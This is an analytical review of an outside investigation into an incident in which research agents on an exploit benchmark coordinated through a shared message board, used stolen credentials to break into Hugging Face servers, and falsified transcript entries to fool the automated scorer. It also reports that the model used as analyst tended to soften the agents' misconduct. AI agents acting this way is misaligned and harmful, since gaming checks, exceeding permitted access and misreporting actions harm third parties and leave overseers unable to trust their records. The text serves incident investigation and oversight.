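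The analyst had instructions to keep trying when a search failed, which could have led it to accept some wrong matches. Giving it messages by agents known to be outside the set and counting how many matches it claimed would have been a useful control. The sample also counts messages rather than agents, so it provides little information about agents that read the board but rarely posted.

The data are probably missing not at random. Some agents ran risky experiments on their own containers, and several seem to have crashed their runs this way. If so, the missing stretches contain more of this behaviour than the surviving ones.

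The transcripts also didn't show when each action took place, only roughly when each run began and ended. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. To check this method, they hid known times one by one and predicted them from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours.

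Known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covers periods where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to order events that are hours apart, but not to decide which of two agents had an idea first if they acted minutes apart or if few known times are nearby.

### Falsified entries

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, so the tool calls and results recorded in those transcripts are not independent evidence of what the agent did. An investigator has to treat them more like self-reports and check them against records the agent couldn't change, such as the logs of the system it was acting on.

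All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The 7% figure is a lower bound, because a search finds the obvious cases and theirs missed some that they already knew about. The errors are also not random, since agents trying to hide how they had got a flag had the most reason to falsify entries. The record is therefore least reliable for the behaviour under investigation. The false entries mislead human readers too, although the agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool only the automated scorer.

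OpenAI's own technical report on the incident states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two reports could both be correct if the graders and monitors use a log separate from those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

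### An AI analyst with a stake in the case

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, and had further copies of the model study the results and write them up. They then checked selected passages themselves.

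GPT-5.6 Sol made some serious mistakes. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. In the search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model flagged ten cases, but only three to six were real. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

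GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Random errors would mainly make the findings less clear, but a bias of this kind would make the agents look better than they were across the whole investigation.

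GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they doubt that they would have caught any. Even an honest analyst may share blind spots with agents that run on the same model. A model from another developer could label a random sample of the same passages, and people could label part of that sample. This would at least show where the two models disagree and which is more often right.

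OpenAI set other limits on the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed on the seven questions with METR, and had the right to remove any non-public information. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published word for word, so readers must rely on paraphrases for the rest. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. To their credit, they also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about the text. This is a reason to read mild wording with some care.

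### The sequence of events

The order of the main events is strongly supported. Wijk and colleagues worked it out from the board and the transcripts, and OpenAI published its own table of events. These are the two sets of times, in UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the main message board | July 8, about 23:00 | July 8, 16:01 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, about 09:40 | July 10, 09:41 |
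| An agent first obtains files from a Hugging Face server | July 11, about 04:40 | July 11, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | July 11, about 16:00 | July 11, 16:07 |

The agreement on the last three events is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the accounts aren't independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI's report drew on their investigation. The accounts also differ on details, such as whether the agent found two working credentials or 14.

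The seven-hour gap in the first row probably arose because the two sides counted different events. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board first made some test entries, and realised only seven hours later that it could use such entries to ask other agents for help. OpenAI's time matches the first test entry. A server log would show both kinds of entry as writes to the same place, so investigators need the agent's reasoning to tell them apart.

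Some steps in the sequence are also well supported as causes. Agents used credentials that another agent had posted, and a recorded chain of messages connects the two. Why the attack faded is less clear. A large share of the agents on the board, including all eleven of the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, so the lockout can't fully explain the decline.

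### The motive for the attack

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal solutions. This conclusion has moderate support at best. It comes from 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, whose transcripts GPT-5.6 Sol tagged with every reason it could find. These were some of the tags:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
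| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two tags apply to nearly all the agents, so they can't show which reason mattered more. When the model had to pick one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might look for the record of another run to see how the scorer had treated it.

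The tags also have the same limits as any stated reasons. An agent that had just read messages about the scorer might repeat them as its reason in its chain of thought, even if it joined mostly because hundreds of others were joining. Agents that joined at the peak may also have had different motives from the few that started the attack.

OpenAI reports a different motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. One fact other than the agents' stated reasons favours Wijk and colleagues' explanation. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how to produce valid flags without solving the tasks. An agent that knew this had little need to steal a flag, but it still needed a way past the check it imagined. It might have wanted a complete solution for that purpose, so this fact doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation.

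One could test the difference by telling some agents in their instructions, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer would then no longer have a reason to attack anyone. They would presumably submit the flag they already had, which is still cheating. Agents that were looking for solutions because they had no flag would carry on as before.

### Whether impossible tasks contributed

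ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues argue that an impossible task leads an agent to search widely for ways to cheat, and that this is how it finds the board. The agent that started the board asked for help after concluding that its own task was impossible. OpenAI describes similar behaviour during training in May, when agents that couldn't access a file they needed began leaving notes for one another.

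These cases make the explanation plausible, but they come only from agents that went looking. OpenAI also compared tasks. Of the 898 tasks in its evaluations, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The association is very strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of impossibility. Some of the 198 tasks may be merely difficult. An agent that solves its task stops working and has no reason to ask for help, while one that can't solve it keeps going and has more time to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part. Impossible tasks may matter mainly because they keep agents working longer. If so, very hard but solvable tasks would be almost as risky. Discussing a task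 on the board also doesn't mean that an agent joined the attack.

The missing comparison is between agents given impossible tasks and agents given hard tasks known to be solvable. An investigator would compare how many in each group joined the attack, using agents with the same model and token budget and including every agent OpenAI launched, whether or not it found the board. The agents didn't choose their tasks, so this comparison would be much less open to confounding than most comparisons between runs.

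Comparing agents with impossible tasks to agents with solvable ones could still underestimate the effect of impossible tasks, because the agents influenced one another. If agents with impossible tasks built the board and agents with solvable tasks then joined it, the two groups might attack at similar rates even though there would have been no attack without the impossible tasks. To include this influence in the measurement, OpenAI would have to run the benchmark in several sealed environments, some with the usual mix of tasks and some with only solvable ones, and count how many of each kind had agents that started to collaborate. Until someone makes one of these comparisons, the hypothesis that impossible tasks contributed to the attack is well supported but not established.

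### Training causes and METR's proposal

Even if impossible tasks started the search, they don't explain why these models responded by attacking another company. The agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded this question, and only OpenAI has reported on it. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It reviewed chains of thought from training runs that contributed to the model and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of the environment increased as training went on, and that the model sometimes earned reward for them. This would explain much of the models' behavior, but a rise during training doesn't show which part of the training caused it.

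OpenAI also reports an experiment, run after the incident, that tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. This is better causal evidence than any reading of the transcripts, but the experiment changed the harness and the prompt together, so it can't show which of them helped.

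METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation before this one began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask what the agents did and why, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already described 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

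| Access METR asks for | In the Hugging Face investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Nearly complete transcripts for agents on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Running the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Out of scope |

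Only the items in the last three rows would test causes directly. With access to the main model, investigators could have replayed runs from the moment an agent found the board, or tried the accurate scoring instructions and the solvable tasks. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first, which is roughly what Wijk and colleagues did.

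A developer also has good reasons to shut down a model that has just attacked another company. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on July 25, four days before it agreed on the terms of the investigation, and later said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. It kept the model's weights in restricted storage. Investigating the causes would require running the model again in an environment much better sealed than the first.
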